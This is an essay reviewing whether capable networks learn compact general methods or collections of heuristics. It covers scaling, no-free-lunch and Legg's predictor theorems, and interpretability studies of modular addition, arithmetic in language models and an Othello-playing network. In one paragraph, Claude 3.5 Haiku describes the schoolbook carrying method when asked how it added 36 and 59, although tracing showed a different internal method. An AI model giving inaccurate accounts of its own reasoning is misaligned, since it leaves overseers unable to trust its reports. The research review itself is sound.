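If the model is right about real networks, it combines two positions that seem opposed. A one-line law predicts a network's overall loss, but what the network learns is a miscellaneous collection of heuristics, much as Minsky would expect. The model also fits Lillicrap and Kording's belief that the rules of Go are heavy-tailed, so that a player always has more of them to learn. The law alone could predict how much lower a larger network's loss would be. Predicting which new skills the network would have would also require a list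 of the quanta and how often each is needed to predict the data, and nobody has such a list for a large model.

The model's fit to the curves is weak evidence for it, because other assumptions lead to curves of the same shape. One rival explanation treats the data as points on a surface with many dimensions, where a network does well on a new case if it has seen a similar one. Ten times as many points bring neighbouring points ten times closer together on a line, but only about 11 per cent closer on a surface with 20 dimensions, so progress is slow but steady. This explanation doesn't need separate skills. The sudden improvements on particular words favour the quanta theory, but it assumes that skills are distinct, and many may depend on others or overlap with them. Learning to write a proof, for instance, presumably draws on hundreds of smaller abilities.

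### What the breadth of current models shows

The most capable models of 2026 have a range of abilities that would have surprised the people who built expert systems. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), a report from the AI news outlet Transformer, describes them as able to carry out many long, complicated tasks without human oversight. It finds little hard evidence that the gains from scaling are about to stop. This strongly supports the claim that one general learning process can produce a wide variety of abilities.

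The models' wide range of ability is much weaker evidence about what they contain. Developers train them on much of the internet and large numbers of books, then on particular kinds of task, for example by rewarding programs that run or mathematical answers that a computer can check. A model that had learned a single general method would do well across all these areas, and so would one that had learned a million separate quanta, since nearly all of them are useful somewhere in the training data.

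Engineers no longer write rules in this kind of training, but they still supply knowledge about specific tasks when they choose the text, commission examples and design the rewards. The training code can stay short because it does not have to contain that knowledge. Byrnes takes the amount of effort needed to prepare a language model for each kind of work as a sign that it has the wrong learning algorithm. Pope could answer that people also study to prepare for new work.

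The quantities differ greatly, though. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day over 80 years would get through about 3.5 billion words, and a trillion tokens is nearly 300 times as many. Either the brain's learning process gets more from each example, as Byrnes thinks, or evolution and the other senses supply much of what a language model has to learn from text, and this comparison can't show which.

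The most informative tests of general intelligence would use tasks unlike anything in the training data. Such tasks are hard to design when the data cover so much and outsiders can't inspect them. Byrnes proposes a different, demanding test, in which AI systems must found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help. He predicts that language models will never pass, whatever further training they receive. The AI researcher Yann LeCun similarly said before he left Meta that scaling language models would not be enough for human-level AI. Transformer calls such doubts a hunch so far, because the record of scaling gives them little support. If the doubters are wrong, that will show how far a simple learning process can go. Researchers will still have to look inside the network to learn whether it succeeded by finding a general method or by collecting skills.

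## Whether a general predictor must be complex

Finding a single general method inside a capable network would be strong evidence for a compact theory. Some mathematical results, however, suggest that no such method exists, or that it can't be simple. The best known is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and others proved in several forms in the 1990s. According to the theorem, all learners perform equally well on average across all possible problems.

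### Averages over all possible problems

Suppose a learner has been told whether each of three kinds of mushroom is poisonous or safe and must guess about a fourth. Only two of the 16 ways to label all four kinds match what it has seen, and the fourth kind is poisonous in one and safe in the other. If both are equally likely, any guess has an even chance of being right. The same reasoning works for any number of kinds. Averaged over every possible labelling, all learners get half of the unseen cases right, so a learner that beats chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others. Many people have concluded that every domain needs its own algorithm, which would support the view that intelligence is a collection of special solutions.

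Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, object to the assumption that all problems are equally likely. If they were, we could learn nothing about the future from the past. Even if the sky had been blue every day for 1,000 years, it would be just as likely to be green tomorrow. They propose giving simpler problems more weight, as AIXI does with environments, and prove that some learner then beats chance. If every mushroom their learner has seen is poisonous, it guesses that the rest are too. "All poisonous" has a very short description, so it keeps a fixed share of the total weight no matter how many kinds of mushroom there are. The learner does better than chance when all the mushrooms are poisonous, and once it has seen enough of them, the cases in which some of the rest are safe have almost no weight.

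Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak", because the gain may be tiny. They get a much better result from a learner that always picks the simplest labelling consistent with its examples. If the true rule takes K bits to describe and the learner sees a small fraction θ of n items, it mislabels at most a fraction of about 2K/(nθ) of the rest. For example, if a rule of 10,000 bits labels 10 million items and the learner sees a tenth of them, it will be wrong on at most about 2 per cent of the others. This holds only if the examples are well spread. If the rule is "copy the first digit" and the learner sees only binary numbers that begin with 0, it will conclude that the answer is always 0. No program can find the simplest labelling in general, so the result applies only to an idealised learner.

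Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, asked whether real data and real networks fit this picture. Nearly all possible problems lack structure, because nearly all long lists of labels, like records of coin tosses, have no description much shorter than themselves. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks to predict the labels in real datasets, then added up the sizes of each compressed network, its code and the corrections to its mistakes. On most datasets the total was far smaller than the list of labels.

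They also took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and ad clicks, and turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column. These images have no shapes or edges, yet a network designed for vision learned to classify them well. Its preference for simple solutions was enough to account for nearly all of this success. They then gave the language model GPT-3 number sequences generated by arithmetic formulas. The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it grew longer. GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, but an earlier model, GPT-2, produced simpler sequences than coin tosses would even before training, when its weights were random.

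These results greatly weaken the no-free-lunch theorem as an argument against general learners, but they give less support to a compact theory. Labels that compress from a million bits to half a million are highly structured by this standard, yet they still contain half a million bits of specific detail. Goldblum and colleagues also point out that transformers do a limited amount of computation on each input, and so can't carry out many short algorithms that would generalise well. The functions that are simple for a transformer are therefore only roughly those with short descriptions.

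Lattimore and Hutter call their bias universal because it favours no type of structured problem over another, but philosophers have disputed that word. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, argues that any learner's starting assumptions must suit some circumstances and not others, so no universal method exists. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that different computable approximations of Solomonoff's method do not always converge, so two learners that approximate the same ideal may keep disagreeing. Any learner that a computer can run must leave something out, and Legg found a way to measure how much.

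### A sequence that defeats any predictor

Solomonoff's method learns every sequence that a computer could generate, but no computer can run it. Legg (2006) asked in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* whether a short program could come close to this generality. He defined a predictor as a program that reads any finite list of bits and always returns a guess at the next one. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. It can use unlimited time, memory and data, and nobody has to know when the mistakes have stopped.

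Under these generous rules, a simple predictor can learn some complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence that starts with a billion coin tosses and continues with zeros forever. But Legg showed that a predictor that can learn every sequence with a description length up to n must itself have a description length of about n.

For any predictor, the proof constructs a sequence on which that predictor is wrong at every step. The first bit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses before seeing any bits, and each later bit is the opposite of what it guesses after seeing all the previous ones.

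A simple predictor might guess 0 at the start and then always repeat the last bit it saw. If each bit of a sequence is the opposite of this predictor's guess, the sequence is 101010…, one of the simplest there is, and the predictor gets every bit wrong. An improved version could predict that alternation will continue whenever the last four bits alternate, and otherwise repeat the last bit. The same construction then gives the eight bits 10100101, repeated forever. A predictor that detects repeating blocks would learn this sequence, but the construction would produce another sequence that defeats it.

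The defeating sequence is barely more complex than the predictor. A program that prints it needs a copy of the predictor and a few extra lines that call it and reverse its answer. Let K stand for description length, p for the predictor, ω for the defeating sequence and c for the length of the extra lines, which is the same for every predictor. Suppose p learns every sequence with a description length of n or less. It never learns ω, so ω must have a description length of more than n, and therefore

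n < K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c

So the predictor's description must be longer than n − c bits. If the extra lines took 200 bits, a predictor that learned every sequence with a description of up to 10,000 bits would need a description of more than 9,800 bits.

Tossing coins doesn't help a predictor, because the program can estimate how likely each guess is and print the less likely bit. The predictor then does no better than random guessing. According to Sterkenburg, the philosopher Hilary Putnam had already used a similar conflict, between being computable and learning every computable pattern, to argue against Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a logic of induction.

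The reply that worked against the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't work here, because that theorem depends on problems with no structure. The sequence 101010… has plenty of structure, and a learner biased towards simplicity ought to predict it easily.

Legg also proved that a predictor of roughly n bits is enough. Among all programs of up to 1,000 bits, some print bits for ever, while others stop or go silent. No general method can tell which are which, but a definite number of them, h, print for ever. A predictor that contains h can run all the programs side by side until h of them have printed enough bits, then copy the next bit from one that matches the sequence so far. In the long run, only the programs that print for ever will have printed enough, and the wrong ones among them are ruled out as soon as they disagree with the data. Writing down h takes about 1,020 bits, including a mark to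 show where it ends, and the rest of the predictor is short.

### Powerful predictors that nobody can prove powerful

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Legg found a similar gap in the theory of prediction. Beyond some value of n, infinitely many statements of the form "program p learns every sequence up to description length n" are true, but the axioms prove none of them.

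Legg's argument follows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem. Suppose a program goes through all possible proofs one by one until it finds a proof that some predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n bits, then prints p. The program has to contain the axioms, code for checking proofs, and n. If the axioms and code take 1,000 bits and n is a million, which takes about 20 bits to write down, the program would be a description of p only about 1,020 bits long. But a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to a million bits needs a description of about a million bits. So if the axioms prove only true statements, the search can never succeed. Legg estimates that such proofs become impossible once n exceeds about 1,000 bits, for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language.

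For each n, one value of h makes the predictor work, but when n is large we can't prove from the axioms which value it is.

Legg concluded that beyond some level of generality, work on prediction has to become mainly experimental. He extended both results to agents that learn from rewards, because they have to predict which actions will be rewarding. The results don't rule out useful proofs about less ambitious learners. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) discusses a learner that weighs hypotheses against the evidence as Solomonoff's method does, but can start from any list of them. If the true hypothesis is on the list with weight w, the learner's expected total error over all time is at most ln(1/w). The error at each step measures the gap between predicted and true probabilities. With a weight of 1/1,024, the total is at most about 6.9.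 This result is short, general and provable, but it assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list.

### Whether nature resembles the defeating sequence

Legg's defeating sequence depends on a copy of the predictor. Weather is not produced by reversing a forecast, and no law of physics seems to contain a model of whoever is trying to learn it. A sequence like Legg's could still arise in a contest between intelligent systems, where someone with a copy of a card-playing program could work out its next move and prepare a reply. But a longer program would not protect the player, since the opponent could copy that too.

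Another of Legg's results makes the theorem seem even more remote from ordinary data. He showed that one short, fixed predictor learns every sequence that a program of any length can generate quickly enough. From some point on, the program must reach the n-th bit in fewer than 2^n steps. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, then predicts the next bit using the first program, in a fixed order, whose output matches the data.

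Only sequences that break this speed limit can force a predictor to be complex. Reaching the 150th bit of such a sequence could take 2^150 steps, which would take a computer running a billion billion steps a second about 3 billion times the age of the universe. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) claims that computable processes include essentially every conceivable natural environment. Even if that is right, a process that a computer can simulate with a steady amount of computation per step is well within the limit, so the short predictor would learn it.

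This predictor is useless in practice, however, because after only 50 bits it would need about 5 × 10^30 steps to make its next guess. Legg's theorem and its exception both concern learners with unlimited time, and neither determines what a learner with limited time and data must contain. Legg suggested restricting the sequences and the predictors, and counting how fast a predictor learns, but he expected the analysis to be much harder. Richens and colleagues give a better reason to expect real systems to be large. They proved that an agent capable of long-term goals must have an accurate model of its environment, and real environments contain a great deal of detail.

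The bound is also small compared with existing systems. Training code of 100 kilobytes is 800,000 bits long, so Legg's theorem does not rule out that such code could learn every sequence with a description of up to nearly 800,000 bits. Nobody needs to predict the sequence that defeats this code, which would come from a program that retrained the model at every step and printed whichever symbol the model gave the lowest probability.

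### Complexity, interpretability and a theory of learning

Some people who work on AI safety have concluded from Legg's theorem that more capable AI systems must be more complex and therefore harder to interpret. A reader raised this argument against a 2025 research plan by Thane Ruthenis, an agent-foundations researcher who hopes to build models of the world that people can read, objecting that a readable model could not also be powerful. The reply was that even the shortest description of Wikipedia would be far too long for anyone to hold in mind, yet people use it easily because it has a clear structure and they look up only what they need.

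That reply is correct, and Legg's own construction supports it. His powerful predictor has a long description, but its workings can be explained in a paragraph because nearly all of the description is a single number, h. Short programs can also be hard to understand, as Wolfram's cellular automata show. Description length measures how much there is to know about a system, but it is a poor measure of how well organised the system is. It does limit complete explanations, because an account that reproduces every output of a system cannot be shorter than the system's shortest description. People who want to know whether a system is deceiving them need a much shorter account, but they may not be able to find one.

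The lesson also relies on confusing a learner with what it has learned. Legg's predictor is a fixed program that receives all past data as input. Its closest equivalent in deep learning is the short training code, not the weights that code produces from the data. For example, a predictor that stores a repeating block can learn a sequence that repeats a billion random bits. It ends up with a billion bits in memory, but its program hasn't grown. So even if every capable network has enormously complicated weights, the theorem doesn't explain why.

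Legg wrote that "elegant and highly general constructive theories of prediction simply do not exist". By a constructive theory he meant, in effect, a full description of a prediction algorithm. In that sense, his conclusion follows for predictors that must learn every sequence up to a high complexity. But a compact theory need not contain a full description of any system it covers. Legg's theorem is a small example, because its proof takes a few lines and establishes something about every predictor anyone could write. A theory of how networks learn could likewise be short even if the networks had no short description, provided that the data people care about have regularities the theory can use.

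## What networks learn when they learn arithmetic

Legg's theorem concerns what a learning program must contain, not what training puts into a network's weights. Researchers have to look inside the network to find that out. Arithmetic is a good place to start because people already have short, exact methods to compare with what the network does.

The cleanest case is addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a single-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, a sign that it had memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the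 training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent, a late jump that researchers call "grokking".

### Adding angles

The network had learned to add numbers by adding angles, as on a clock face. If a meeting starts at 8 and lasts 7 hours, it ends at 3. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210. These add up to 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90, and 3 is at 90 degrees.

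The network also gives each number an angle on a circle. It represents the angle by its cosine and sine, which fix the position of a point on the circle, and it adds two angles by means of identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Here a and b are the two numbers and w is the angle between one number and the next. The network then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which has its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

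On the clock, 3 scores 1, but 2 and 4 each score 0.87, so a little noise could produce a wrong answer. Adding circles with different step sizes widens the gap. A second clock that moves 150 degrees every hour also gives 3 a score of 1, but it gives 2 and 4 a score of −0.87. When the two clocks' scores are added, 3 scores 2 and no other hour scores more than 1. The trained network used five circles, with steps of 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a full turn. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

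Nanda and colleagues supported this account with several tests. A formula made of the five waves explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's reduced the loss on unseen pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Deleting the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while deleting all the others slightly improved it. The improvement suggests that the formula leaves out mostly noise.

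They also found that the circles formed gradually, well before the jump in accuracy. The jump came when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers. Without some such penalty, the network did not grok. Training had clearly replaced a long list of answers with a short method. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replicated the result for addition modulo 113, but noted that the mathematics of waves is specific to modular addition.

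### A second algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some of them used a different procedure. They called the procedure with angles the Clock and the other the Pizza. A Pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint of the two inputs.

On a clock face, the point halfway between 8 and 7 lies at 225 degrees, and the point halfway between 2 and 1 lies opposite it, at 45 degrees. Both pairs add up to 3 in clock arithmetic, and the midpoint of every pair that adds up to 3 lies on the same line through the centre. To find the sum, the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on or, allowing for noise, which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in.

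The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock, 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10, but both halfway points are at the centre. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs are still hard to tell apart. The scores therefore differ between the two algorithms:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues looked for this in a trained network by keeping only one of its circles at a time. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. With one circle, that network got 33 per cent of the answers right, and with three it got 91 per cent, because the circles are weak on different pairs of a and b. A Clock network with three circles got every answer right.

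The Clock has to multiply its inputs, which a transformer can do through attention, the operation that combines information from different positions in the input. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary layers compute easily. Zhong and colleagues built networks with adjustable attention strength. With little attention, the networks mostly learned the Pizza, and above a fairly sharp threshold they learned the Clock. The threshold was higher for wider networks.

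Most of their networks fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers and between 6 and 12 per cent of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in clean circles, although all the networks solved the task perfectly. Some placed the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues counted a network as circular only if its main patterns were almost pure waves, so some of the rest may have used a less tidy version of the same arrangement. Still, the networks found a surprising variety of solutions to a simple task.

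### A common description

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the variety is superficial. Its account starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists, so the two remainders together determine the number.

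This method is exact only when the modulus has suitable factors, and 113 and 59 are prime. McCracken and colleagues think the networks use an approximate version. The neurons (the individual units of a layer) that share a frequency respond to answers close together on that frequency's circle. Each group narrows down the answer, and the network outputs the number on which the groups agree. Clock and Pizza networks compute each group's result differently but combine the results in the same way.

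This account makes a prediction about numbers. If a network picks m frequencies at random, McCracken and colleagues prove that the right answer leads every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of its own score, with probability at least ρ, whenever

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, an even chance and a lead of a tenth, four frequencies are enough. For a modulus ten times larger, six are enough. McCracken and colleagues trained networks of several designs on moduli of very different sizes, and the number of frequencies did grow roughly as the logarithm of n. One simple kind of network, with a single hidden layer and no trainable representation of its inputs, is an exception and learns every possible frequency.

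The result resembles the history of the rule about corners, edges and faces, where apparent exceptions turned out to fit a broader rule. But the broader description of these networks doesn't determine which frequencies a network will pick, and predicting which sums a Pizza network is likely to get wrong still requires the formula with the extra factor.

### Heuristics in language models

The networks discussed so far only did addition. Language models learn arithmetic as a small part of learning to predict text, and *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found a much less tidy mechanism in them. The paper studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J as they were, with no extra training in arithmetic. The prompts were short problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300 and one of the four basic operations.

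Nikankin and colleagues first located the parts of the model that matter for arithmetic. They ran the model on one sum, replaced the activity of a single part with its activity on a different sum, and measured how far the answer shifted. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt, and the layers in the second half of the model work out the answer there. This circuit alone scored 0.96 on a scale where the whole model scores 1 and a model with all its parts held at their average activity scores 0. Within each of the later layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to do the arithmetic. Roughly 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation were important only for that operation.

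Nikankin and colleagues then plotted when each neuron responds and found recognisable patterns, which they sorted into five kinds.

| Kind of heuristic | Example of when the neuron responds |
|---|---|
| Range | The answer is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | The first number is even |
| Digit pattern | A number has 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
| Identical numbers | Both numbers are the same, so that subtraction gives 0 |
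| Several results | The answer to a division is 4, 5 or 7 |

To classify a neuron, a program took one heuristic at a time and listed the arithmetic problems that heuristic should cover. It then made an equally long list of the problems on which the neuron had its strongest effect. If the two lists shared at least 60 per cent of their problems, the program assigned the heuristic to the neuron. A neuron could have more than one heuristic. This procedure classified 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.

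The subtraction 226 − 68 = 158 shows how such rules can combine. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of all numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises those of numbers from 150 to 160. Only 158 gets a boost from all three. No neuron has subtracted step by step, as a child does by borrowing from the tens column. The child's method works for numbers of any length, but these three rules would not single out the answer to 5,226 − 68.

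Nikankin and colleagues tested their account by removing neurons from the model. When they removed all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the sums it covers fell by an average of 29 points from 95 per cent, more than accuracy on other sums. The model still got most of these sums right, partly because other heuristics also supported the answer. They then removed neurons from several heuristics that apply to the same sum. The model failed far more often than when they removed as many neurons from heuristics that do not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer from the heuristics that apply brought accuracy close to zero throughout the part of training they studied. The heuristics developed gradually, and the researchers found no sign that they had replaced an earlier mechanism.

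These tests show that the neurons matter for the sums they respond to, but they are weaker evidence that the neurons work independently. Parts of a single algorithm would behave similarly, because removing the part that computes a final 8 would spoil the answers that end in 8. Nikankin and colleagues also expected the model to fail on sums with too few heuristics. The sums it got wrong had more heuristic neurons on average than those it got right, though their neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support.

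### Numbers on a helix

A few months later, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reported in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that language models use a form of the Clock. They tested three models on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Nikankin and colleagues had also studied two of these models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and the third was Llama3.1-8B.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" reports that the models it studies represent a number in two ways at once. One part of the activity grows steadily with the number, like a position on a line. Other parts trace circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. The number 36 is in the same place as 6 on the circle of ten, and just over a third of the way round the circle of a hundred.

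To test whether the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it an addition problem, replaced its activity for the first number with a helix approximation of a different number, and measured how much this raised the score of the new correct answer. Transplanting the model's real activity for that number raised the score by 8.34 at the best layer. The helix, with only nine components, raised it by 7.21, and a standard statistical summary of the same size raised it by 6.13. In GPT-J, attention heads move the helices of the two numbers to the last position, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for their sum, and later layers turn that helix into the answer.

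Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge gaps in their evidence. The helix did worse than the statistical summary on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation. They could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one, though they suspect it uses the trigonometric identities. They also say the Clock may be only one of several methods the model uses, and the evidence for it was weaker in Llama3.1-8B.

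In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses two paths in parallel. One adds "something near 36" to "something near 60" and estimates a sum near 92. The other uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to get a final 5 from what amounts to a memorised table of one-digit sums. Together they give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model for its method, it instead described the one taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

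### Whether the findings conflict

Many of the heuristics could be ways of reading the helix. For example, a wave that repeats every ten numbers and peaks at those ending in 8 reaches 0.81 of its peak at numbers ending in 7 or 9, so a neuron that responds only above 0.9 detects a final 8. A wave of period 100 that peaks at 165 stays above 0.6 from 151 to 179, which is almost the range in the table. It also does so from 51 to 79, but the linear part of the helix can rule those numbers out. Nikankin and colleagues knew of earlier evidence for such waves and treated it as part of their account, since some of their heuristics rely on them. The two studies are therefore compatible as descriptions of how the models represent numbers.

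Kantamneni and Tegmark still disagree with Nikankin and colleagues about how the model gets from two numbers to their sum. In the first account, it performs a systematic rotation, while in the second, many separate heuristics each add support to an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that would settle this. Claude's table of one-digit sums is a third possibility. It is memorised, but it has only a hundred entries and applies to every pair of numbers, so it is more systematic than most of those heuristics.

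A method that captures the rule of addition should also work for numbers outside the training range. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports an experiment on a small Llama model with extra training in addition. A simple classifier could read the last digits of both numbers from the model's activity, but it found almost no trace of the last digit of their sum. The paper concludes that training can produce an orderly representation of numbers without a procedure for adding beyond the training range. This conclusion may not hold for larger models, in which Kantamneni and Tegmark did find a helix for the sum.

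Two other papers from 2026 point to a mixture. *Close enough?* (2026), on errors in multiplication, reviews evidence that slow waves estimate the size of an answer while fast ones determine its remainders, and that models have separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. This resembles Claude's rough and exact paths. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds waves in the number representations of many kinds of language model, but whether a simple classifier can separate the remainders depends on the data, the network's design and the training method. Finding waves in a model therefore does not show that it adds with them. Most likely, language models represent numbers in an orderly way and add them by a partly systematic patchwork, but the evidence comes from mid-sized models that answer in a single step and are far weaker than the best systems of 2026.

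### What a solved task can show

Addition has a compact theory, so any untidiness in how a network adds comes from the network and its training. Small networks that learned only addition often found short methods, but nobody could have predicted from the theory of addition whether a given network would learn the Clock, the Pizza or something else. The language models use thousands of neurons for a task with a one-page solution, and GPT-J still gets about a fifth of sums of two numbers below 100 wrong. A compact theory of a task is therefore a poor guide to the mechanism a network will use for it. A theory of learning might do better, and McCracken and colleagues' formula for the number of frequencies is a small example of one.

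Models use a patchwork for arithmetic even though a short method exists, but this doesn't show that they use one everywhere else. Training on ordinary text does little to reward perfect addition, and the small networks trained only on addition learned neat methods. Abilities that matter more for predicting text may have neater mechanisms. Researchers could also miss such mechanisms. They recognised circles because they already knew trigonometry, and there is no textbook method to compare with for planning or understanding a story. Nikankin and colleagues say that they chose their categories by eye and may have imposed human ideas on the models.

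Adding is also only part of using arithmetic. The pattern that responds to a 6 and a 9 in Claude is also active in texts that contain no written sum. In a list of astronomical measurements, it helps predict that a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes ended at minute 45. In a citation, it helps work out the year of a journal's 36th volume, 1995, from the journal's founding. When Anthropic's researchers replaced this pattern with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. So Claude uses a general tool for adding last digits in very different settings. To use it, the model must first recognise that a column of figures or a citation calls for addition, and find the right numbers to add. The researchers could not yet explain this ability, which is closer to general intelligence than the addition itself.

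## Whether networks learn the rules of a game or of physics

What happens next in a board game or a solar system depends on a state that changes over time, such as the positions of the pieces or the planets. Researchers say that a network has a world model if it represents such a state internally and uses it. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent able to pursue long-term goals must act as though it has a world model, but their theorem doesn't specify the model's form. A network could apply the short rules that govern the state, or it could combine many heuristics that usually give the same answers. Games and simulated planets are good for testing which of these a network does, because researchers know the rules exactly.

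### Reading a network's activity and changing it

The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a network's internal activity. Suppose a network has processed the first 20 moves of a game. A researcher records its activity as a list of several hundred numbers, does the same for thousands of other games, and trains the probe to predict from each list whether a certain square is empty. If the probe predicts accurately on new games, the activity contains information about that square.

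This result can mislead in two ways. A powerful probe may itself calculate the contents of the square from a record of moves that the network merely passed along. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes and compare them with probes on a network with random weights. The network may also contain information that it never uses. For example, a network that picks the largest of five numbers starts with all five, so a probe could read the smallest one from its early layers even though that number has no effect on the answer.

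A stronger test is to change the activity so that it encodes a different state, then check whether the output becomes the right answer for that state. A change in output alone is not enough, because any damage to the activity is likely to cause one.

### The board inside an Othello network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, applied both tests to a network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move must trap one or more opposing discs in a line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li and colleagues wrote each game as a list of squares in the order of play, and trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data included no picture of the board and no statement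 of the rules.

After training, the network's top prediction for the next move in Othello was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. Memorisation could not explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and it still made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time on games outside its training data.

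They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the network's activity, got at least a fifth of the squares wrong. A probe with one more layer got only 1.7 per cent wrong at the best point in the network. On a network with random weights, the same kind of probe got 26 per cent wrong.

To test whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues changed its activity until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for predictions that still matched the original board. The edits worked just as well on boards that cannot occur in a legal game, so the network could not have been relying on positions memorized in training.

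Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why the linear probe had failed and the board's representation had seemed tangled. The probe looked for each disc's colour, but the network records whether the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Suppose one number in the activity is +1 for that player's discs and −1 for the opponent's. A black disc then gives +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, so no fixed weight can turn the number into "black". When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to report "mine", "yours" or "empty", accuracy rose from about 75 per cent to over 99 per cent. They could also change a disc's owner in the network's representation by adding one fixed list of numbers to the activity at each layer, and the network then made an average of 0.10 mistakes per position.

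### How the network works out the board

A short program could reconstruct the board by replaying the game and flipping the trapped discs after each move. An eight-layer transformer can't do this for a long game, because each step needs the result of the one before and a game can have 60 moves. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, examined the network's neurons and circuits to find out what it does instead.

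The report found many rules that each deal with a small part of the board. One is that if someone has played on A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and later layers have to correct the error. Other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves so far, which is useful because nobody can reach a corner in the first few moves.

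Further rules connect the board to the legal moves. A move can be made legal by 1,036 patterns of discs, and neurons in three of the later layers detected about three-quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. Removing such neurons from the middle layers lowered the probability of the moves they support by an average of 1.5 per cent and barely affected other moves. The report's best guess is that the network uses many independent heuristics, though its evidence does not rule out a single short algorithm operating alongside them.

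This is consistent with the earlier experiments, because the network uses the heuristics to compute the board. Similarly, hundreds of local reports can produce an accurate map of a flood even if some are wrong, as long as the others correct the errors. A network can therefore have a world model, in the sense that it represents and uses the state, without following the rules by which the state changes.

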